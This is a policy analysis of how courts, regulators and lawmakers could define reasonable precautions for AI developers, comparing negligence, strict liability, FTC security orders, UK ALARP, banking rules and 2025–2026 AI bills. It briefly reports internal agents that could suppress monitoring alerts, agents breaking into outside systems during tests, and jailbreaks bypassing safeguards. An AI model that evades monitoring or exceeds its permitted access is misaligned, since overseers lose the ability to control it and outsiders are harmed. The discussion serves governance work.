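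A California court has ordered related cases against OpenAI to proceed together, which OpenAI supported and two plaintiffs opposed (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Coordination should reduce conflicting decisions, but it doesn't guarantee a final judgment. In 2025, a federal court refused to dismiss a claim against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, over a teenager's death. That case and four related ones settled in January 2026. Most tort claims settle, so the companies may wait years for a binding answer about what reasonable care requires.

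### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the animal causes. Support for applying the rule to AI companies grew in the autumn of 2026, as more incidents came to light.

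Supporters of strict liability argue that the company that profits from a model should pay for the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. In the invented example's base case, the developer buys the $50 million safeguard and $20 million in expected loss remains each year. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss because the developer did what the law required. Where the chances are ten times smaller, the developer can leave the safeguard out and the victims bear $10 million. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, likewise asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

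Supporters also argue that courts are badly placed to judge the design of an AI system. Under strict liability, the developer decides whether a safeguard is worth buying, and a court doesn't have to. In the base case, the developer expects to pay $100 million a year in compensation without the safeguard and $70 million with it, including the safeguard's cost, so it buys. In the case with smaller chances, it expects to pay $10 million without the safeguard and $52 million with it, so it doesn't buy. If it has estimated the probabilities correctly, it makes the same choices as under the Hand formula. If its estimates were too optimistic, it pays more compensation than it expected.

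The best argument for strict liability is that the probability of harm is the hardest number in the Hand formula to estimate, and the developer knows more about it than a jury does. Under strict liability, courts would still have to decide what caused the harm and how much it cost, but not which safeguards a reasonable company would have chosen.

Strict liability affects how much a company does as well as how carefully it does it. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to run fewer risky agents, even if it runs each one carefully. Under negligence, it can double the number of agents without paying more in damages, as long as it takes reasonable care with each.

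Courts probably won't adopt strict liability for AI on their own, although they already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Developing a model that can carry out cyberattacks might qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to extend the list.

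Product liability is another route, and parts of it are strict. A court would first have to treat the model as a product, and Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if the model is a product, product liability may not help when a developer causes harm with a model it uses only internally, or when a thief steals the weights.

### Replies to strict liability

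**Benefits to other people.** Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could make developers withhold useful abilities, because they pay for the harm but don't collect all the benefits. In another invented example, a security tool each year earns its developer $30 million, saves other organisations $200 million and causes $50 million in expected harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $180 million a year from the tool, but a strictly liable developer loses $20 million and withdraws it. Under negligence, the developer could offer the tool as long as a court agreed that doing so was reasonable.

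This objection is strongest for dual-use abilities that defenders need, and weaker when a company's own agents break into outside systems during a test, because the public gains little from those break-ins.

Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A company that publishes a model's weights may earn little from them, yet it could owe compensation years later when people it has never dealt with use the model in attacks. Supporters of strict liability could answer that a company should keep a model private if it can't pay for the harm that publication causes.

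Courts typically don't hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once the object has left the maker's control. If they treated published weights the same way, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a dangerous model instead of keeping it on its own servers, where it can apply more safeguards. A legislature that wanted strict liability would have to address this incentive explicitly.

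**Insolvency.** No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. In the base case, suppose a court would always find the developer negligent for leaving out the safeguard and order it to pay for the whole harm, up to the value of its assets. The table shows how much expected liability the developer avoids by buying the $50 million safeguard.

| Developer's assets (invented) | Liability avoided under negligence | Liability avoided under strict liability | Does the developer buy the safeguard? |
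|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $80 million | Under both rules |
| $5.5 billion | $55 million | $44 million | Only under negligence |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $16 million | Under neither |

Negligence gives the developer slightly more reason to buy the safeguard, because a developer that takes due care owes nothing. Under strict liability, it still has to pay if the harm occurs despite the safeguard, a 0.2% chance. The difference depends on the court knowing which safeguard was due, and supporters of strict liability doubt that it would. But the example shows that a stricter rule doesn't always lead to more care.

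Neither rule would lead the $2 billion developer to adopt the safeguard, although it is well worth having. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort law can't give a company a financial reason to prevent harms much larger than its resources. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider full liability unfair. The choice between negligence and strict liability therefore matters least for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

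Insurance could solve part of this problem. If a company had to buy cover for the full $10 billion, its premium would reflect the whole risk, and an insurer might charge less if the company had good safeguards. That works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's warning to investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite it. An insurer would also have to estimate the probability of harm, so it would face the measurement problem instead of the jury.

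### Changing negligence instead

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule because it is flexible enough to cover careless internal use, theft of weights and open release as well as ordinary products. But Ramakrishnan would have courts change the rule in two ways.

The first is to widen the duty of care. Developers would have to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The customer defrauded by a sales agent could then sue even though the loss was only financial.

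Under the second change, if a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by behaving like a human criminal, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour, and the developer could try to show that it had taken proper care. A more aggressive version would require the developer to prove that it had.

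The second change would help the victim of an agent's overreach, who rarely has access to the developer's records. It would probably help victims of misuse less, because a model that answers a cleverly disguised question about a pathogen hasn't obviously malfunctioned, and the victim would still need to show which safeguard was missing. The change also leaves the victim without compensation if the developer persuades the jury that it was careful.

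A legislature could instead make companies strictly liable for harm their own agents do to outsiders during tests and internal use, and leave customers' misuse to negligence. The companies decide how to deploy and contain those agents, and outsiders can do little to protect themselves. But the 2026 intrusions happened while companies were testing what their models could do, and having to pay for every accident during such tests would give companies a reason to run fewer of them.

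### Liability can discourage a company from looking

Ramakrishnan considers this a general weakness of liability, and calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own models, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating those dangers and disclosing what they find.

The pending suits show how a company's disclosures can be used against it. LASST took much of its account of the intrusion from OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent review. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its published finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

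A company that refuses to investigate also takes a legal risk, because a jury may find that a careful company would have tested its model. But the victim then has to prove what the test would have found, which is usually harder than pointing to a report in which the company's own staff described the danger.

A company probably has more incentive to avoid investigating its model's risks under negligence, where the case often depends on what the company knew or should have known. Strict liability makes that knowledge less important and gives the company a financial reason to learn about the risks. The company still has some reason not to investigate, since its internal records can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm.

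Ramakrishnan concludes that the United States urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs. Government bodies or credibly neutral experts would have the power to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce their models' risks, so a developer could no longer protect itself by not running a test.

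## How have regulators defined reasonable precautions in other fields?

A regulator that acts before anyone is harmed has to tell companies what it expects of them, and the word "reasonable" is too vague on its own. Regulators of data security, workplace safety and banking have had decades to work out how to make it more specific.

### Data security: learning from breaches

The United States has no general federal law on how companies must protect personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has filled much of the gap with a 1914 statute, which Congress later extended to "unfair" and "deceptive" practices that harm consumers. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC argues that careless security meets this test. It brought 89 cases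 over inadequate data protection between 2000 and 2023, according to Troutman's *FTC Releases 2023 Privacy and Data Security Update*.

The Atlantic Council's *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* examines how the FTC argued many of these cases. To show that a company should have known better, the agency pointed to published warnings, cheap fixes and its own earlier complaints. It faulted the clothing company Guess for website flaws that experts had warned about since at least 1997, and the device maker TRENDnet for storing login details unencrypted when free software could have protected them. Its 2022 complaint against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, cited its 2018 complaint against Uber, which had described the same mistake with access keys.

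The hotel group Wyndham challenged this approach after hackers broke into its systems three times. It argued that the FTC had never told it which security measures it needed. In 2015, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected that argument. It held that a company has fair notice of what a civil law on business conduct means if it could foresee a court finding its conduct unlawful. The court read the statute as requiring a cost-benefit analysis much like the Hand formula. It accepted that some cases would be borderline, but did not consider Wyndham's one of them because, according to the FTC, the company had no firewall at all at critical points in its network and had let some users keep factory-set passwords.

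Wyndham also argued that a business can't treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimized the business itself. The court rejected this argument because it could think of no reason or authority for it. A court would probably also reject the argument if an AI developer made it after a criminal misused its model.

**The LabMD ruling.** The FTC had less success when it tried to dictate a company's future security practices. LabMD was a medical laboratory whose billing manager had a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) because the order set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

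The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The FTC says LabMD's programme is unreasonable because it lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that *x* is unnecessary, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. The order doesn't show which expert is right, so the FTC can't prove a violation. If the court ordered LabMD to add *x*, the FTC could come back for *y* and then *z*, and the court would end up managing the company. The judges suggested that a narrow order telling LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable.

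The two rulings are compatible. A statute can require reasonable care and leave courts to judge conduct afterwards, but an order that exposes one company to penalties has to specify what the company must do. The LabMD court assumed, without deciding, that negligent security was unlawful. Under SB 1047, a court might similarly have penalised a developer for taking too little care, but struggled to enforce an injunction that told it only to adopt "appropriate safeguards".

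The FTC rewrote its orders after losing in court. Andrew Smith, then its consumer protection director, explained on the FTC's blog in January 2020 that new orders required specific safeguards, such as encryption, staff training and prompt software updates, to address the failures described in each complaint. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and senior company officers had to certify compliance every year. Of the 14 later orders that the Atlantic Council studied, 12 required routine penetration testing and six required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

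The FTC's June 2026 order against Illuminate Education, a school software company, shows how detailed these orders have become. A hacker had obtained the data of 10.1 million students, and the FTC alleged that a vendor had warned the company about its weaknesses almost two years earlier. *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.* requires encryption, scans for weaknesses every four months, yearly penetration tests and staff logins that resist phishing. It bans login codes sent by text message, but lets the company propose an equally secure alternative for written approval. These specific requirements give a court something to enforce. The order also keeps the older, general duty to assess foreseeable risks every year and design safeguards against them, which covers risks that nobody had thought of when the FTC wrote the order.

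The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) made similar requirements binding on financial firms. Two commissioners dissented because of the burden on smaller firms, JD Supra reports.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) saw a deeper problem with the FTC's case-by-case method. It argued that the agency borrowed the language of negligence but in effect made any company that collects personal data strictly liable. *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (Sperry, 2020) argued that the more specific orders dealt with only a small part of the criticism. The objection has some force, because most companies settle and courts rarely check whether the FTC weighed the costs properly.

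Ohio lets companies rely on standards that technical bodies have already written. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a company sued in tort over a data breach a defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 standards. How much the company has to do depends on its size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

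The company has to prove that it qualifies. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warns that this may be hard, because many of the frameworks have no standard certification process. Two experts could therefore disagree about whether a company conforms, as they could have about LabMD's security programme, but they would both be applying the same framework.

**Would this work for AI?** The FTC was able to give "reasonable" a meaning because companies kept making the same mistakes. In the Atlantic Council's study, twenty complaints from 2005 to 2024 involved data stored without encryption. State laws also require companies to report breaches, so the agency had many failures to learn from.

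AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks could break the safeguards on some recent models, a weakness comparable to a factory-set password. A regulator could use the FTC's method to fault a developer for that. The method is much less helpful for judging the best-defended models, because there is no record of past catastrophes to show whether a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break is good enough.

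Ohio's approach is harder to copy for now. Its one-year grace period suits encryption standards, but AI models change faster. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Adjusting the duty to a company's resources would also be a mistake for catastrophic misuse, because a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large developer's.

### Workplace safety: when a precaution costs too much

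British law requires employers to protect people's health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual meaning of the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim over a miner's death, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether the mine's owner should have made an underground roadway secure. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if it can show that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

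The Hand formula weighs cost and benefit equally, but under the Edwards test a company may have to take a precaution that costs considerably more than the harm it prevents. The Edwards test also puts the burden of proof on the company instead of the victim. This would make a large difference in a case about an AI model, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the duty, also describes it as reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, subtracts any savings from a precaution's cost before making the comparison. It requires the disproportion to be gross in every case but doesn't define "gross". In evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1987, HSE suggested rough multipliers: costs up to three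 times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones.

With a multiplier *k*, the earlier formula becomes:

$$B \leq k \times (P_0 - P_1) \times L$$

The table applies this to the invented example from the previous section, in which a $50 million safeguard removes four-fifths of the risk of a $10 billion harm.

| Multiplier | Most a developer must spend if the safeguard prevents $80 million in expected loss | Lowest yearly chance of harm at which the $50 million safeguard is due |
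|---|---|---|
| 1 (even balance) | $80 million | 1 in 160 |
| 3 | $240 million | 1 in 480 |
| 10 | $800 million | 1 in 1,600 |

With a multiplier of ten, two experts would both require the safeguard even if one put the yearly chance of harm at one in 160 and the other at one in 1,600. A test weighted toward precaution is therefore useful when the probability is uncertain, though at some point the developer spends a great deal to prevent very little harm. The test is also based on the company's own sacrifice, so it could leave out the burden on users.

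The test has a weaker legal basis than its influence suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was an injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, Britain's main workplace safety law.

**How much risk is tolerable?** HSE also published figures for the risk that may remain. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it divided a person's yearly risk of death from an activity into three bands, meant as guidelines rather than rigid limits.

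| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

These bands work well for falls from ladders but poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people in a country of 68 million. The average person's added risk is about 1 in 680,000 a year, close to the broadly acceptable band. HSE had a separate guideline for such events, which treated an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. The 1% chance in this example is 50 times that limit. A regulator that borrowed HSE's figures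 for AI would need this guideline much more than the bands.

**Inspectors and good practice.** Most British employers never do this arithmetic. HSE's inspectors mainly compare a workplace with established good practice for the same job. *Expert guidance on risk management* gives HSE staff separate advice on unusual work, where good practice doesn't yet exist, and on sites where a disaster is possible, such as nuclear and petrochemical plants. Operators of those sites have to demonstrate that they have reduced the risk far enough.

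This is the closest match to a powerful AI model, and the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe follows the same approach. But a chemical plant's operator can estimate the chance of an explosion from the failure rates of its valves and pumps, which are known from decades of incident reports. With AI classifiers, attackers look for new weaknesses after engineers fix the old ones. The probabilities in an AI safety case therefore rest much more on judgement and go out of date much sooner.

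A country could build an expert inspectorate for AI faster than it could collect such data. AISI already has staff who can break safeguards and judge the results. But outside testing of AI models has mostly depended on the developers' cooperation, whereas an HSE inspector can enter a workplace without an invitation and order dangerous work to stop.

### Banking: a duty to check, record and report

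Banks can't look into a customer's mind any more than an AI company can, so the law requires procedures from them instead of results. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. A bank has to:

1. identify each customer and, for a company, the people who ultimately own or control it;
2. judge how risky the customer is, with simpler checks for low risks and closer ones for high risks;
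3. watch for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer;
4. keep its records for at least five years;
5. report suspicious activity to a national financial intelligence unit without warning the customer.

An examiner can check whether a bank did these things even if nobody proves that a customer laundered money. Regulators can also punish a bank for a poor programme. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion after it left most of its transactions, by value, unmonitored for years.

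The evidence on how much crime the system stops is discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports. Neither figure measures deterrence, because nobody can count the criminals who stayed away from banks or had to pay more to hide their money.

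Banks' reports are more useful to investigators who already have a suspect. In a 2020 review, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The GAO also estimated that, of 11 banks it reviewed, the three smallest each spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance and the three largest each spent less than 1%.

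Those costs leave out the customers whom banks turn away because checking them isn't worth the effort. Banks also have a reason to over-report, since a regulator may punish them for missing a criminal but rarely for reporting an innocent customer. US institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. An AI company with a similar duty would probably over-report too, and many of its reports would concern biologists, security researchers and novelists.

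Banking procedures suit SB 1047's original attribution requirement better than its safeguards requirement. Identity checks and five years of records could have preserved evidence that a provider deletes after 30 days, but they would also have reduced privacy, as described earlier. An AI company, like a bank, sees enough cases of common crimes such as fraud to learn what suspicious use looks like. But it has almost no examples of someone using a model to prepare a biological attack, so it would have to base its monitoring rules for that mostly on experts' guesses.

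US banks have generally had 30 days after detecting a suspicious transaction to report it. That can be soon enough to follow money through a chain of accounts, but it would usually be too late to stop a cyberattack.

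## What do AI laws and bills require so far?

AI laws have so far followed banking law more closely than workplace safety law. They mostly require a developer to write a plan, follow it and report serious failures. A developer can do all of that without being adequately safe. For example, its plan might allow it to release a model once the biology safeguards have held out against an expert for ten minutes. If the model passes that test, the developer has met a duty to publish and follow its own plan. If the law required the developer to be adequately safe, a regulator or court could find that ten minutes was too short.

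| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it demands of safeguards | Who judges | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published plan, which the developer must follow | State attorney general | No duty to trace users |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | No duty to trace users |
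| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and those that sign the code must find the remaining risk acceptable | European Commission | Marks on AI-made content, but no duty to trace users |

### California and New York

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects the model's weights. The law doesn't set a level of safety that the framework must achieve. The same was true of the July 2025 version, which "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis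 of the bill, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The plan is still more binding than a voluntary one. A developer that breaks its plan violates the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. But the developer may rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore still relax their requirements in response to a less careful competitor. The law may also encourage companies to write vague plans, because those are harder to violate.

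The Assembly committee explained this light approach by saying that early rules might prove useless, but waiting for better evidence might leave no time to act. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. The committee proposed yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their plans, but the final law doesn't require them.

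New York came closer to requiring developers to be adequately safe. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* explains. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the ban and a yearly independent audit. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

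The strictest proposals also failed in other states, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026.

Neither state requires a developer to identify the user behind a harmful action. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The July 2025 version of the bill required these reports to include only the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualified. The final law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion on that ground alone.

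### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", so they must reduce the risks as well as describe them. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

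The Act doesn't specify how far a developer has to reduce the risk. Under the safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them with a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories' safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning well enough for the way they release the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights would therefore struggle to meet this requirement with refusals that others can quickly remove.

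Developers still write the criteria, so the code could end up close to SB 53 in practice. Unlike SB 53, however, the Act imposes its own duty to mitigate, so the Commission can reject a developer's judgement. Whether it does so will determine how strict the EU's standard is. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to it. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

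The Act covers one part of attribution by requiring providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The mark shows that an AI system made the content, but it needn't identify the account or user.

### What the White House has done without Congress

President Trump signed an executive order on AI cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, companies may voluntarily give the government access to certain leading models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, and the order expressly rejects mandatory licensing. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the resulting framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information,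 outsiders can't tell what result would count as a failure.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department came much closer to licensing when it imposed the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. By then, Anthropic had repaired the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. The repair's success rate is the closest thing to a standard in the episode, but it applied to a single jailbreak, and other developers couldn't have learned from it how robust their own safeguards needed to be. Export controls are also meant to determine who may receive a technology, not whether its safeguards are adequate.

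On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI executives. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and lists "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", which implies nobody can enforce it in court. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It said it wouldn't tolerate "inadequate corrective action", which is no clearer than "reasonable".

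The administration mainly argues that the courts can set the standard. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Many Republicans also worry that new rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

### Who would decide what is safe enough?

Members of Congress have proposed several other answers, described below. None was law as of the latest reports on them, from September and October 2026.

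| Proposal | Stage | What it would demand | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | A plan that meets federal minimums; for the largest developers, a check that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers and the Commerce Department |
| Senate talks | No published text by mid-September | "Reasonable" steps to prevent harm | Commerce secretary, with appeals to federal courts |
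| Cantwell framework | Principles, October 2026 | "Proportionate safeguards" under federal standards | Government and outside testers |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Reasonable care in design; no unreasonably dangerous defects | Courts |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, autumn 2026 | Reasonable limits on models' hacking abilities | Courts |
| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Compensation for harm, even after reasonable care | Courts |
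| Stop Rogue AI Act | House bill, 2026 | Standards for deploying agents securely, voluntary for most organisations | NIST would write the standards |

The most detailed of these is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish a plan and follow it. But a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the plans, and independent auditors would check each year whether developers kept to them.

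Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This test is easier to pass than the Hand formula if the model is useful. In the earlier base case, a careful developer had to buy the $50 million safeguard. If the model brings $1 billion a year in benefits, those outweigh the $100 million in expected harm, and the developer could pass without the safeguard. The developer would also have an incentive to estimate the benefits generously. The under secretary could still require specific safeguards by including them in the minimum requirements.

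King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because licensed verifiers, unlike technical standards written into law, can adapt as methods change. Developers hire their own verifiers, a weakness the bill tries to correct by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had checked fell short, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

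Two smaller provisions affect open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights could count as a substantial modification, which would require a new risk assessment. The bill also exempts information people can already find elsewhere, unless the source is another AI model of the same general kind. So a developer couldn't claim that exemption just because a rival's open-weight model gives the same answers.

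The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and that the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer requested one. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Federal officials could restrict a model on such grounds only through this procedure, so it would have governed the June restrictions on Anthropic if the government had based them on an imminent catastrophic risk.

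Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that includes a "duty of care". Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The government might also be able to block a release, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

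Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Asking developers for proof would help a regulator get evidence, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between experts like the one the judges imagined in the LabMD case.

Thune argued that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without losing the United States' lead in AI. Trump replied that existing powers were enough, which suggested he wouldn't sign the bill.

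Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would have NIST write the standards instead. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her framework, which includes continuous testing, independent audits and closer review of systems with dangerous capabilities. Government experts might test whether systems can help with nuclear or biological weapons, and outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell's staff had not yet decided how to enforce the framework.

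In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other safety groups asked for the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" because they don't trust AI companies to write their own rules.

### Liability bills

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responds to the summer's intrusions. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. But Hawley told Roll Call that the plan would hold developers liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. The difference matters because recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, while a company can act unreasonably without noticing the risk. A victim of the Hugging Face intrusion could point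 to OpenAI's alerts in May and June as evidence of recklessness, but a company that received no warnings would be much harder to sue under that standard.

Hawley compared agents to other products and argued that whoever makes one recklessly should pay if it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. The bill would also apply criminal penalties for hacking to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

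The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley introduced with Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, covers all AI systems. It would treat them as products, which would settle a question that state courts have left open. A victim could sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care in the design, but would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In the hospital example, that might mean showing that a classifier would have blocked the request for the worm.

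The bill also includes strict liability. A developer would have to pay for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone uses or misuses it in a foreseeable way, even if the developer had taken all possible care. The victim would still have to prove the defect, so the word "unreasonably" keeps part of the argument about what is safe enough. Several details would help victims:

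- The design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer couldn't easily disown what an agent did by itself.
- Harm includes purely financial loss and emotional distress, which negligence law often excludes.
- A product that breaks a safety regulation counts as defective, but obeying the regulation doesn't protect the developer.
- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can recover from the deployer.

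Under the bill, a developer wouldn't be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification. This protection doesn't cover changes that the developer could reasonably have anticipated. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model could count as such a change, since the industry knows that people do this.

Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would go further by holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. If both it and the FRONTIER Act became law, a developer could satisfy its verifier before release and still owe compensation afterwards.

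### Who would be able to trace an agent?

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the proposal that deals most directly with attribution. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that deploy agents. The standards would cover checking what agents do, keeping tamper-proof logs of their actions and maintaining an inventory of every agent. Josh Gottheimer, who wrote the bill with Mike Lawler, wants companies to "know exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. Security companies such as Palo Alto Networks support the bill.

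The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. They would help a firm reconstruct what its own agents did, but would not help it identify the account behind an outside attack. SB 1047's first draft would have made the developer responsible for tracing such an attack to an account.

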